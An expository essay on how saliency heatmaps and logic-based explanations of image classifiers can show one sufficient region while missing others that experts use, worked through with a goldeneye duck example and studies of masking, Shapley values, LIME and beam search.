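# Why a single sufficient explanation of a classification can miss other features that matter to experts

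## What a heatmap shows and how an expert explains the same image

The common goldeneye and the Barrow's goldeneye are diving ducks that look much alike, and birders tell the males apart by several small marks at once. *Improving Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) uses the pair as an example. The common goldeneye has a round cheek patch and striped wings, while the Barrow's goldeneye has a kidney-shaped patch and checkered wings. The researchers took neural networks that name the species in a photograph and coloured each photograph according to how much each area had mattered to the answer. The map averaged over eleven networks picks up both the cheek and the wing. According to the researchers, the map from a single network, printed beside it, picks up less.

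A network can often classify an image correctly from only part of the evidence, and a heatmap of one network usually shows one such part. A birder, a radiologist reading a scan or a dermatologist examining a mole would point to more features. A feature may be missing from the heatmap because the network never learned it, or because the heatmap omits something the network did learn, and the heatmap can be identical in both cases.

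### From image to heatmap

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list. The classifiers that matter here are mostly convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through a series of layers. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger patterns such as a dog's face or a bird's legs. Engineers train the network on labelled images, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The last layer gives every label c a score S_c, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

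P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The probability P_c is the network's confidence in the label, and it depends on the scores of all the classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that lowering the scores of the other classes is enough to raise the probability of a class. A cheek patch may therefore raise the confidence in "common goldeneye" mainly because it looks unlike a Barrow's goldeneye's and so lowers the score for that species.

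The most direct way to find out what a network relies on is to mask part of the image with filler and see how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square step by step across photographs. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the face hidden and the ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the label depended most on the wheel, although the strongest response in the network's top convolutional layer came from text on the bodywork. A problem with masking is that the filler is also input to the network. Li and colleagues (2021), in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a review of their own work at Oregon State University, note that the borders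 of a black or grey patch can act as features, while a weak blur leaves too much of the original evidence in place.

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is an overlay on an image that shows how important each region is to the classifier's output. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) formally define it as a rule that assigns every pixel a value, given the image and the classifier. The definition doesn't specify what the value means, and its meaning differs among the common methods.

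Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps measure each pixel's importance by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. Near the given image I₀, the score is roughly linear, S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w holds these derivatives. A pixel is bright in the map if a tiny change in its value would change the score a lot.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which works in the last convolutional layer of a network. This layer holds a stack of small grids that each record where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average derivative of the class score with respect to its cells, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative sums to zero. The resulting heatmap is coarse (14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they used) and has to be stretched to the size of the photograph.

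LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the inside of the network. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the network's confidence for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original and keeping only a limited number of patches. A patch's score is its coefficient in that model.

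A bright spot on a gradient map shows something narrower than most viewers would expect. Samek and colleagues explain that derivatives indicate what change would make the image more or less like a car, rather than which parts of the image are evidence for a car. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues suspected that such a map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object. They wanted to outline whole objects, so they used colour to extend the bright area over the rest of the object.

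### How experts explain in print

Pazzani and colleagues set heatmaps from their own laboratory next to figures that specialists had published to teach others. The melanoma figure comes from *Diagnosis and management of cutaneous melanoma* (Mar, Soyer and colleagues, 2020), an article for general practitioners. It is a magnified photograph of a skin lesion. According to the caption, asterisks mark milky pink areas without structure, carets mark white streaks, and arrows mark an atypical pigment network. The glaucoma figure is a photograph of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Arrowheads mark wasted tissue around the disc, and arrows mark notches in its rim.

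The bird figure comes from the Government of Canada's *Barrow's goldeneye*, a page for duck hunters, who have a practical reason to distinguish the Barrow's goldeneye from the common goldeneye because only the Barrow's is at risk in eastern North America. For the adult male, the page lists a white crescent on the face, darker upperparts, a black spur along the side, a short bill, a flat forehead and a purple gloss on the head. Even the averaged heatmap, which picks up both the cheek and wing marks, covers only some of the features a thorough birder might mention.

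The names in these figures matter more than the arrows. "White streaks" and "rim notching" are findings in their own right, which a specialist can teach to a novice as an intermediate step between the image and the diagnosis. A heatmap has a single colour scale, so if it paints the cheek and the wing the same red, the viewer still has to work out that the cheek's shape and the wing's pattern were informative. A region map cannot show some features at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain.

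Experienced birders seem to want field marks named. Pazzani and colleagues showed 21 of them bird photographs with five kinds of annotation and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that each annotation emphasised the areas important for identification and that they would recommend it. Arrows with labels got median ratings of 7.0 and 6.5. Heatmaps got 3.0 and 2.0, the lowest of the five. However, the heatmaps were Grad-CAM maps from a VGG16 network, so birders may have marked them down for failing to highlight field marks as much as for being heatmaps.

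### One duck, two regions, three networks

An invented classifier makes the vocabulary easier to pin down. Suppose it knows two labels, common and Barrow's goldeneye, and the photograph is of a male common goldeneye in which only the cheek and the wing carry information. Three networks, A, B and C, all give the correct label with a confidence of 0.98 when the whole bird is visible. Masking brings out the differences:

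| Regions left visible | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheek and wing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cheek only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Wing only | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A **sufficient set** is a set of regions that yields the label when everything else is masked. The required confidence is a choice. Li and colleagues require at least 90% of the confidence on the full image, which is about 0.88 here. At that threshold, the cheek alone is sufficient for A and C, the wing alone is sufficient for A, and B needs both. If the correct label only had to score highest, B's cheek alone would also be sufficient, at 0.70.

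A **minimal sufficient explanation** is a sufficient set in which removing any region changes the label or lowers the confidence below the required level. Network A has two, the cheek alone and the wing alone. Network B has one, the cheek and wing together. Network C also has one, the cheek alone.

A region is **necessary** if it belongs to every minimal sufficient explanation of the image, and **relevant** if it belongs to at least one. For network B, both regions are necessary. For network C, the cheek is necessary and the wing is not relevant. For network A, both regions are relevant but neither is necessary, because the network gives the same label if either one is removed. Regions that can replace one another are **redundant**. This term describes only their role in the network's answer, not their value to a birder.

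Li and colleagues came across Network A's behaviour in practice while testing heatmaps on ordinary photographs. In a picture of a school bus, the network classified the bus confidently from a small patch alone, and it was still confident when they removed that patch and left the rest.

### Why a region stays dark

Suppose now that a heatmap of one of these networks lights up the cheek and leaves the wing dark, and a birder objects. The wing may be dark because

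- (a) the network does not use it;
- (b) the network can use it, but the explanation shows another sufficient set;
- (c) it is not informative in this image, or experts disagree about it.

Network C is an instance of (a). The birder's objection then concerns the network itself, which has learned half of what it should and won't be able to tell the two species apart when the duck turns its head away. Network A is an instance of (b) if the explanation presents only the cheek. The network can still classify the duck when the cheek is hidden, so the fault lies with the explanation. Masking the cheek distinguishes the two cases, because A's confidence drops only to 0.93 while C's drops to 0.50, which is chance for two species. The heatmap alone can't distinguish them, and neither can accuracy on complete photographs, where all three networks do equally well.

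The same doubt applies to the goldeneye figure. If a single network's map misses a field mark, the network may be like C or like A. The average of eleven maps shows both marks, but this doesn't settle which kind the first network is, because some of the other ten may use a region that it ignores.

In (c), the difficulty lies in the bird rather than the network. Pazzani and colleagues begin their list of the common goldeneye's field marks with its gold-coloured eye. But the USGS identification page *Barrow's goldeneye* lists a yellow eye for that species too, so the eye helps to tell a goldeneye from other ducks but is of little use for telling males of the two species apart. A classifier that had to choose between them would be right to ignore it. Other marks can't be seen in most photographs. The Government of Canada tells hunters to check whether they can see through the nostrils and to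 count the white wing feathers, four to six on a Barrow's and seven or eight on a common. Females lack the males' face patch, and Audubon's *Barrow's Goldeneye* describes them as "not always safely identified". The same problem occurs in medicine. Mar and colleagues warn that some melanomas are pink or skin-coloured and relatively featureless, which leaves an expert few features to mark on the image.

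Experts can also agree on a feature but disagree on where it is. All About Birds' *Barrow's Goldeneye Similar Species Comparison* describes small white spots along a mostly black wing. The USGS page places a row of white spots on the scapulars, the shoulder feathers that lie over the base of the wing. Two careful annotators, each following a different page, could outline the same spots differently, and a heatmap might match one outline and miss part of the other.

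### Faithful to the network, or in agreement with the expert

The masking experiment tests **faithfulness**, which is how well an explanation matches what the classifier does. The birder's objection concerns **agreement with experts**, which is how well the explanation matches the features experts point to. The literature calls this plausibility. No usable heatmap is completely faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the network, which nobody could read. Ribeiro and colleagues settle for local fidelity, which means the explanation should be right about how the model behaves on images similar to the one being explained.

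Selvaraju and colleagues tested in separate experiments how faithfully Grad-CAM heatmaps reflect the network and how closely they match where people look. In the first, they masked patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the change in the network's score with the intensity of the heatmap. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both put the patches in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. This was higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of three earlier methods, but still a weak match. In the second, they used a network that answers questions about pictures and compared its heatmaps with maps of where people had looked to answer the same questions. The correlation was 0.136 over 1,374 pairs of question and image. The difference between the two correlations means little, because they come from different tasks and networks, and the people were not chosen for expertise.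 But both are low, which suggests that a heatmap can be a poor guide both to what the network uses and to where people look.

A heatmap can be right about what a network uses and still highlight an area no radiologist would mark. Li and colleagues applied their own heatmap method to a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, trained on more than 10,000 images. On some images, the bright area fell on printed characters in the corner, and further checks showed that for some patients the character alone was enough for the network to report the disease. Removing the characters from the data made the classifiers generalise significantly better.

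The opposite failure, a heatmap that looks right but misrepresents the network, is harder to notice. An earlier method that the same group had relied on scored well in tests of whether the brightest point falls on the object. Other researchers then found that heatmaps from this family of methods tend to follow strong edges whether or not the classification depends on them. Objects usually have strong edges, so the maps looked sensible. In the duck example, a birder would accept a heatmap that highlighted the cheek and wing for network C, even though it would be wrong about the network.

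## How heatmap methods score regions that can replace one another

Network A in the duck example recognises a common goldeneye from the cheek alone or from the wing alone. A heatmap of this network may colour both regions, one of them or neither, and any of these maps can be correct because heatmap methods use different definitions of "importance". Exact definitions from logic-based explanation make the differences easier to follow. This branch of research treats a classifier as a formula and works out which features guarantee its output.

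### Sets that fix the label and sets that can change it

Suppose a classifier N gives the label c to an input with feature values v. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, state the two standard definitions. An **abductive explanation**, also known as a prime implicant, is a set X of features whose values guarantee the label whatever the other features are:

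for every input x: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then N(x) = c

A **contrastive explanation** is a set Y of features that could change the label while everything else stays the same:

for some input x: x_i = v_i for all i outside Y, and N(x) ≠ c

Both sets must be minimal in the same sense as a minimal sufficient explanation. A minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest one, since an image can have one minimal set with a single region and another with five.

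Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation of the same input. Suppose an abductive explanation X and a contrastive explanation Y of the input v had no feature in common. By the definition of Y, some input differs from v only in the features in Y and gets a label other than c. But that input agrees with v on all of X, so by the definition of X it must get the label c, which is a contradiction.

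In the duck example, each region is either visible or masked. Network A has two abductive explanations, {cheek} and {wing}, and one contrastive explanation, {cheek, wing}, because the label changes only if both regions are masked. Network B needs both regions, so it has one abductive explanation, {cheek, wing}, and two contrastive ones, {cheek} and {wing}. Showing a single abductive explanation therefore leaves out one of the two regions for network A and neither for network B, and showing a single contrastive explanation does the reverse. The rule also gives a quick test for a necessary region. If masking the cheek alone can change the label, then {cheek} is a contrastive explanation, and every abductive explanation must contain the cheek.

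The word "contrastive" has a less settled meaning in work on images. Kelly and Chockler use it in one place for a set whose removal loses the label, and elsewhere prove that a contrastive explanation is equivalent to a set that restores the label on a blank image. Both are minimal changes that switch the output, but the first is made to the photograph and the second to the blank image.

### What the rest of the image may contain

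An abductive explanation guarantees the label for all possible values of the other features, which is a strict requirement for a photograph. If the cheek were the explanation, the classifier would have to answer "common goldeneye" even with a Barrow's checkered wing pasted next to it, or with noise in place of the rest of the duck. Image researchers usually use a much weaker test, in which they replace everything outside the explanation with one filler and check that the label stays the same.

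*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) defines an explanation relative to a set K of contexts, the situations that the person asking is willing to consider. The chosen features must produce the outcome in all of them. If K contains every possible input, the result is an abductive explanation, as Kelly and Chockler prove. If K contains only the blank image, the result is a minimal sufficient explanation for one filler. Choices of K between these two include several fillers, or another photograph as the background. The claim that the cheek is sufficient is therefore incomplete without a statement of what may surround the cheek.

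A practical reason for the weaker version is that the known efficient ways to compute abductive and contrastive explanations need a linear or monotonic classifier. A monotonic classifier never loses the label when more of the image becomes visible, but image classifiers easily break this condition. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a ResNet50, a common convolutional network, labels "ladybug", as it does the whole photograph. When they uncovered another ten or twenty pixels (the paper gives both numbers), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. For such a classifier, the rule that every sufficient set overlaps every set whose removal loses the label is not guaranteed if "sufficient" only means that the set keeps the label when one filler covers the rest of the image. The rule still holds for sets that keep the label however much or little of the rest is masked. If such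 a set did not overlap a set whose removal loses the label, masking only the second set would have to both keep and lose the label.

A sufficient set can also be weaker evidence than the term suggests. The same network labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The minimal set that kept the label had a confidence of only 0.04, which was still the highest among a thousand labels but too low to be convincing. Kelly and Chockler's program ReX needed about 4% of the image to keep the label, averaged over three networks and three collections of photographs. Ranking pixels by LIME instead raised this to about 14%. Matching the original confidence took between 53% and 59% of the image with every ranking they tried. A heatmap that shows only the first sufficient set may therefore leave out most of what affects the confidence, though much of that is probably background that no expert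 would miss.

Kelly and Chockler propose a stricter target, the complete explanation, which is a minimal set that yields the label on its own and whose removal loses the label. For network A, this set is the cheek and wing together, so it includes the missing field mark. A complete explanation doesn't always recover what is missing, as an example with a three-region network will show.

### One number for each region

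Most heatmap methods don't return sets. They give each region a number, and the number has to stand for everything the region does alone and in combination. Two idealised networks show how much gets lost. Let c and w be the visibility of the cheek and the wing, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible), and let f be the output for "common goldeneye". The network that accepts either region computes

f = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − w)  (cheek OR wing)

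and the network that needs both computes

f = cw  (cheek AND wing)

Both give 1 for the whole duck and 0 for a blank image. Five common ways of scoring a region give these results:

| Score for cheek, wing | Cheek OR wing | Cheek AND wing |
|---|---|---|
| Removed alone from the full image | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Added alone to a blank image | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient at c = w = 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
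| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Zeiler and Fergus removed one region at a time by covering it with a grey square. In the OR network, the output stays at 1 when either region is removed, so both score 0 and the heatmap would mark no part of the duck as important. Adding one region at a time to a blank image fails on the AND network instead, because neither region changes the output by itself. The gradient with respect to c is 1 − w for OR and w for AND. When the whole duck is visible, w = 1, so the gradient is 0 for OR and 1 for AND, which matches the removal scores.

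The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a region's effect on the output over all the orders in which the regions could appear. With two regions, the cheek appears either first or second. In the OR network, it raises the output by 1 if it appears first and by 0 if it appears second, so its score is 1/2. In the AND network, it raises the output by 0 if it appears first and by 1 if it appears second, so its score is also 1/2. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating these values. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from the blank image to the full one. Along this path c = w = t, so the cheek's score is the integral from 0 to 1 of 1 − t for OR and of t for AND, which is 1/2 in both cases.

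So the two methods that never leave a contributing region dark in this example do not show whether the regions replace each other or depend on each other. The three networks in the first section show the same thing less neatly. Calculated from the confidences in that table, the Shapley values of cheek and wing are 0.25 and 0.23 for network A, which can do without either one, and 0.265 and 0.215 for network B, which needs both. No reader would see a difference between those two maps. Network C, which ignores the wing, gets 0.475 and 0.005. A Shapley heatmap can therefore help with the birder's first doubt, whether the network uses the wing at all, but it does not help predict what happens when the duck turns its head.

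LIME falls in between. If all four combinations of visible and hidden regions count equally in its linear fit, each region gets 1/2 in both networks, like a Shapley value. But LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, and as the weight of the blank copy approaches zero, the scores approach the removal scores, 0 for OR and 1 for AND. Changing the weighting can therefore lower the scores of the same two field marks toward 0 in the OR network, even though the network itself hasn't changed. If the user lets LIME keep only one patch, it has to drop either the cheek or the wing, although they are equally good.

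The symmetry of this example protects the wing. With three regions, a method can light up one route to the label and almost hide another. Suppose a network tells goldeneyes of either species from other ducks, a task for which the yellow eye is informative. It recognises a goldeneye from the eye alone, or from the cheek and wing together:

f = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − cw)  (eye OR (cheek AND wing))

| Score | Eye | Cheek | Wing |
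|---|---|---|---|
| Removed alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at full visibility | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Three regions can appear in six orders. The eye completes the evidence in the four orders where it comes first or second. In the other two, whichever of the cheek and wing comes second completes it. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 for the eye and 1/6 each for the cheek and wing. On a colour scale, the cheek and wing would be a quarter as bright as the eye, and a display that hides everything below half the maximum would show only the eye, even though the cheek and wing together are fully sufficient. A network that simply adds up the evidence, f = (4e + c + w)/6, would have the same Shapley values, but its output for the cheek and wing together would be only 1/3.

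A complete explanation in Kelly and Chockler's sense can also omit a relevant feature. The eye and cheek together yield the label, and removing both leaves only the wing, which can't yield it alone. The eye and cheek therefore form a complete explanation without the wing, even though the wing is as relevant as the cheek.

### Why common tests miss the omission

Most automatic checks of heatmap methods mask or uncover regions in the order of their scores. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image, uncovers the highest-scoring regions first and records the classifier's confidence after each step. A deletion test starts from the full image and masks the highest-scoring regions first. The area under the resulting confidence curve should be large for insertion and small for deletion. Two related measures use a fixed selection of top regions. Sufficiency is the loss of confidence when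 only the selected regions remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the loss of confidence when only those regions are masked, so higher is better.

Take a photograph with ten regions of equal size: cheek, wing and eight patches of water. One heatmap ranks the cheek first and the wing second. The other ranks the cheek first and the wing last, behind all the water. The areas, with straight lines between the steps, come out as follows:

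| Ranking | OR: insertion | OR: deletion | AND: insertion | AND: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheek, wing, water | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Cheek, water, wing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the OR network, insertion gives both heatmaps 0.95. The cheek restores the label at the first step and later steps cannot raise the output further, so the wing's rank does not affect the score. The cheek also has perfect sufficiency. Deletion detects the omission in the second heatmap, because the label survives until the last region is removed. Comprehensiveness for the top two regions is 1 with the first heatmap and 0 with the second. In the AND network, insertion detects the omission but deletion does not. This follows from the definitions at the start of the section, because insertion measures how soon the ranking contains an abductive explanation and deletion measures how soon it contains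 a contrastive one.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* recounts how Li's group encountered both halves of this table in practice. Their first method, I-GOS, searches for a mask that lowers the class score as far as possible, while penalizing large or ragged masks. Direct searches of this kind tended to get stuck in poor solutions. The OR duck suggests one way this can happen. When the whole bird is visible, the gradient is 0 for both regions, so a search that follows the gradient cannot make progress. I-GOS also lowers the score of images on the path between the photograph and a blurred baseline, as in integrated gradients, and the gradients are nonzero halfway along that path.

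I-GOS did well on deletion but often poorly on insertion. Its masks could disrupt the evidence without covering it, much as a tiny, carefully chosen change can make a classifier fail on an image that looks the same to a person. The group's second method, iGOS++, therefore also searches for a mask whose region restores the score by itself. It adds noise during the search and penalises mask edges that cut through areas of similar colour, so that the masks follow the parts of an object. Compared with I-GOS and older methods such as Grad-CAM, iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 66% to 73% on a grid of 7 by 7 cells and from 59% to 72% on finer grids. This makes it better at finding sufficient evidence, but when an image has several sufficient regions, a mask can score well on insertion while showing only one of them.

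The school bus example in the first section came from this work. For most images, the insertion and deletion curves of I-GOS roughly mirrored each other, but for some, including the school bus, they did not. These images each had a good insertion score and a bad deletion score, so the researchers concluded that a single heatmap may be insufficient for them and began to search for several explanations of each. Averaging scores over thousands of photographs can easily hide this combination, because a heatmap that is simply wrong also gets a bad deletion score.

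### When the filler changes the answer

All of these scores treat a masked region as an absence of information. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that this assumption can fail badly. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, to detect tumours in brain scans. It detected the tumour in a full scan, but when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour in view, the output changed to "healthy". Masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" in general, even when the researchers spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

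This distortion is called missingness bias. It can make redundant regions look necessary and useless ones look sufficient. Suppose grey filler pushes a duck classifier towards "Barrow's". Hiding the wing then lowers the confidence in "common" even if the cheek alone is enough, so network A looks like network B. If the filler pushes towards "common" instead, almost any part of the photograph will look sufficient. Kelly and Chockler point out that in the extreme case, the blank image already gets the label, so the minimal explanation is the empty set.

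Researchers measure the bias by comparing how often each label occurs among masked images and among the originals. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of frequencies are equal. Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without changing the network. Their method, MCal, replaces the vector z of class scores with Wz + b. They fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image agrees with the network's prediction for the unmasked one. With two labels, W and b contain only six numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so ordinary training finds the best correction of this form. The bias grows with the masked area, so they recommend a separate correction for each amount of masking.

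In tests on eight medical datasets, three of images (brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides) and five of text or tables, MCal reduced the bias without harming accuracy. The reduction was often at least as large as that from retraining on masked inputs or altering the architecture. On the brain scans, MCal also improved the sufficiency scores of LIME and SHAP explanations.

That last result is less reassuring about redundancy than it sounds. MCal learns to reproduce the original label from a masked image, even when the mask covers the tumour. A corrected network will therefore tend to keep its label when little evidence is left, which is what a good sufficiency score requires. The researchers also report sensitivity, a measure on which a smaller loss of confidence after removing the top features is better because it indicates a robust model. In a comprehensiveness test, the same small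 loss would lower the heatmap's score. Both readings can be right, because a network can be robust thanks to redundant evidence that the heatmap shows only in part. MCal makes masking experiments more believable, but checking for redundancy still requires removing the highlighted region and examining what remains.

### Equal credit or none

Even if the masking works perfectly and two regions are interchangeable, it is not obvious what score they should get. Two papers from a group centred on the University of Oslo argue against splitting the credit between the regions, though from somewhat different positions.

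The earlier paper, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), treats redundancy as a test of reliability. If a weather model receives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the extra column shouldn't change which factor counts as important. The paper's Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) measures how far an explanation drifts under a harmless change and converts the drift Δ to a score of 1/(1 + Δ). The harmless changes are small amounts of noise, redundant features, further training of the model, and gradual shifts in the data or over time. For the redundancy score, the researchers make one feature an increasingly close copy of another. They then compare the original explanation, with the copy's score deleted, to a new one computed after merging the two features.

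In the OR duck example, if the wing is treated as the copy, the cheek has a Shapley value of 1/2 before merging and the merged feature has a value of 1. The drift is therefore 1/2 and the reliability score is 2/3. A method that gave the cheek 1 and the wing 0 would have no drift, so it would get a perfect reliability score for network A even though its heatmap would not highlight the wing.

Sengupta and colleagues tested several methods on brain recordings, smartphone sensor data and Norwegian electricity demand. Redundancy drift was between 0.97 and 1.00 for integrated gradients and between 0.76 and 0.98 for SHAP. These values correspond to reliability scores of roughly 0.50 to 0.57. They also duplicated one axis of a motion sensor. Integrated gradients scored the original axis 0.42 and the copy 0.40, while SHAP scored them 0.33 and 0.31. The researchers count this near-equal split as a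 failure. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.81 for redundancy, well below its 0.99 for stability under noise.

These figures need some caution. The drift table gives SHAP a negative value under further training, but the paper defines drift as a distance, which can't be negative. The group's own method, MCIR, has a drift of exactly zero throughout, but a note explains that this is true by construction. The paper also says that MCIR merges the duplicated sensor axis correctly, but the table for that test has no row for MCIR. A method that returns the same explanation for every input gets a perfect ERI but gives the user no information. The researchers acknowledge this and call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

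A later paper sets out the method in full. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, score a feature by the information it adds to what its close relatives already provide. MCIR stands for Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio. For feature i, the method selects a small neighbourhood of strongly dependent features and computes

C_i = 2U_i / (U_i + J_i)

Here U_i is the information that feature i adds about the model's output once its neighbours are known, and J_i is the information that the feature and its neighbours give together. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the neighbours already determine the feature, and 1 if the feature is informative and the neighbours alone are not. The score describes a whole dataset, whereas a heatmap describes a single image.

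If every photograph showed both the cheek and the wing, and each perfectly predicted the other, both would score 0. The researchers acknowledge that statistics alone can't determine which of two exact duplicates is the original, so an extra rule would be needed to choose which one keeps the credit. The formula also seems hard to reconcile with the earlier claim of zero drift. Two duplicates in each other's neighbourhood score 0, but the merged feature, with no neighbour left, scores 1, a drift of 1. The zero drift reported in the ERI paper seems to depend on a different version of the score or on such an extra rule. Like the Shapley value, MCIR can also give features the same scores whether either one is enough or both are needed. If the cheek and wing were each visible in a random half of the photographs, independently of each other, each would score about 0.76 in both the OR and AND networks.

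Sengupta and colleagues tested MCIR on 561 features from smartphone sensors, simulated and real electricity data, and the internal features of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They report that its advantage was clearest when they injected near-copies of existing features, and that comparisons on real data were mixed. They did not test whether it gives a person looking at a photograph a better account of the visible evidence.

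The argument for equal credit is that if two regions do the same job, nothing in the network's behaviour justifies colouring one and not the other. But the scores then depend on how finely someone divides the image. Suppose a duck's wing and cheek are each sufficient for the classification. If each is a single region, each gets 1/2. If the wing is instead divided into nine patches, each sufficient alone, the ten regions share the credit equally and the cheek's score falls to 1/10, although the network and the image are the same. Giving no credit to redundant features avoids this dilution and suits an engineer who wants to know which sensor to remove. But if two sensors can replace each other, only one can be removed safely, and a reader who sees two zeros may conclude that neither matters.

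The ERI paper describes methods such as SHAP as redistributing importance arbitrarily. The MCIR paper says that Shapley results differ under correlation because they measure different quantities, not because Shapley values fail in general. This seems the better view. In network A, the questions "What would be lost without the wing?" and "Can the network use the wing?" have different answers, and no single number can give both.

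Merging redundant features into one would solve the scoring problem, and it does no harm when the features are the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Merging field marks, however, hides the distinctions an expert wants to see. Li and colleagues found this problem in an earlier method that tried to condense a network's reasoning into a few concepts, each with its own heatmap. When one feature identified some members of a category and another identified the rest, the method could combine them into a single "this or that" concept and still reproduce the network's predictions perfectly. For downy woodpeckers, one concept highlighted the red spot on the male's head and a different area in females, which have no such spot.

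More usefully, the MCIR paper's evaluation compares two lists of top features by checking both whether they name the same features and whether they name members of the same correlated groups. Applied to a photograph, this would count a heatmap of the cheek and a heatmap of the wing as agreeing about network A, while still recording them as different regions. A heatmap user would need to know which regions form a group, and whether any one of them is enough for the classification or all are needed. Finding that out means testing regions in combination, and even a coarse grid of 49 patches has about 560 trillion combinations.

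## Searching one image for every region that is enough for the label

Nobody can test every combination of 49 patches, but a computer can try a few thousand promising ones in about half a minute. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), from the Oregon State group that had come across the school bus example, built such a search in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. They wanted to know how many images have more than one minimal sufficient explanation, and how to show a person several at once.

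### Growing a set patch by patch

The search divides a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. It looks for minimal sufficient explanations at the threshold used for the duck, 90% of the network's original confidence, with black as the filler. The method is a beam search, which means that it carries a fixed number w of candidate sets forward at the same time:

1. Compute an ordinary heatmap of the image and average it within each patch, so that every patch has a score.
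2. Start with the w highest-scoring patches, each as a set of one.
3. Extend each set in 15 ways, by adding in turn each of the 15 highest-scoring patches that it does not yet contain.
4. Run the network on all the extended sets and keep the w sets with the highest confidence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sets reach the threshold.

With w = 15, each round takes at most 225 runs of the network, so growing the sets from one patch to ten takes at most about 2,000 runs. Testing every set of ten patches in a 49-patch grid would take about 8.2 billion runs.

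For network A, the duck's cheek and wing are each sufficient alone. A search with width w = 1 would start from whichever had the higher heatmap score and stop there, whereas one with w = 2 would find both.

The search can miss regions that the heatmap from the first step ranks low. It can expand a set of nine patches only by adding one of the 15 highest-ranked patches outside the set, and those 15 always rank among the top 24. An explanation of ten patches or fewer therefore cannot contain a patch from the lower-ranked half. If the heatmap ranks the wing low, the search may never try it. Shitole and colleagues found fewer explanations for a ResNet-50 than for their main network, and they suggest that the heatmaps guiding the search may explain the difference.

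They also tried a brute-force search, which tests every combination of a given size among the ten highest-scoring patches. It misses any combination that includes one of the other 39 patches.

### How many explanations an image has

Shitole and colleagues ran the search on VGG, an older convolutional network, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. For 80% of the images, they found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, about a fifth of the picture. When they used Grad-CAM or I-GOS heatmaps to choose the patches, ten were enough for only about half of the images.

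A birder would hardly see two sets that differ by one patch as two explanations. The researchers therefore counted sets as distinct only if they shared no patches or, in a looser count, at most one.

| Search | Mean number, no shared patch | Images with just one | Mean number, one shared patch allowed | Images with just one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of the top ten patches | 1.56 | 87% | 3.16 | 79% |
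| Beam search, w = 3 | 1.72 | 84% | 4.18 | 65% |
| Beam search, w = 15 | 1.87 | 79% | 4.51 | 59% |

The paper's conclusion is based on means of about two explanations per image without overlap and about five with one shared patch. But the means are inconsistent with the percentages, which come from a separate table. In the widest search without overlap, 79% of images had one explanation, 15% had two, 2% had three and 1% had four. For the mean to be 1.87, the remaining 3% would need about 23 explanations each, but a search of width 15 returns at most 15.

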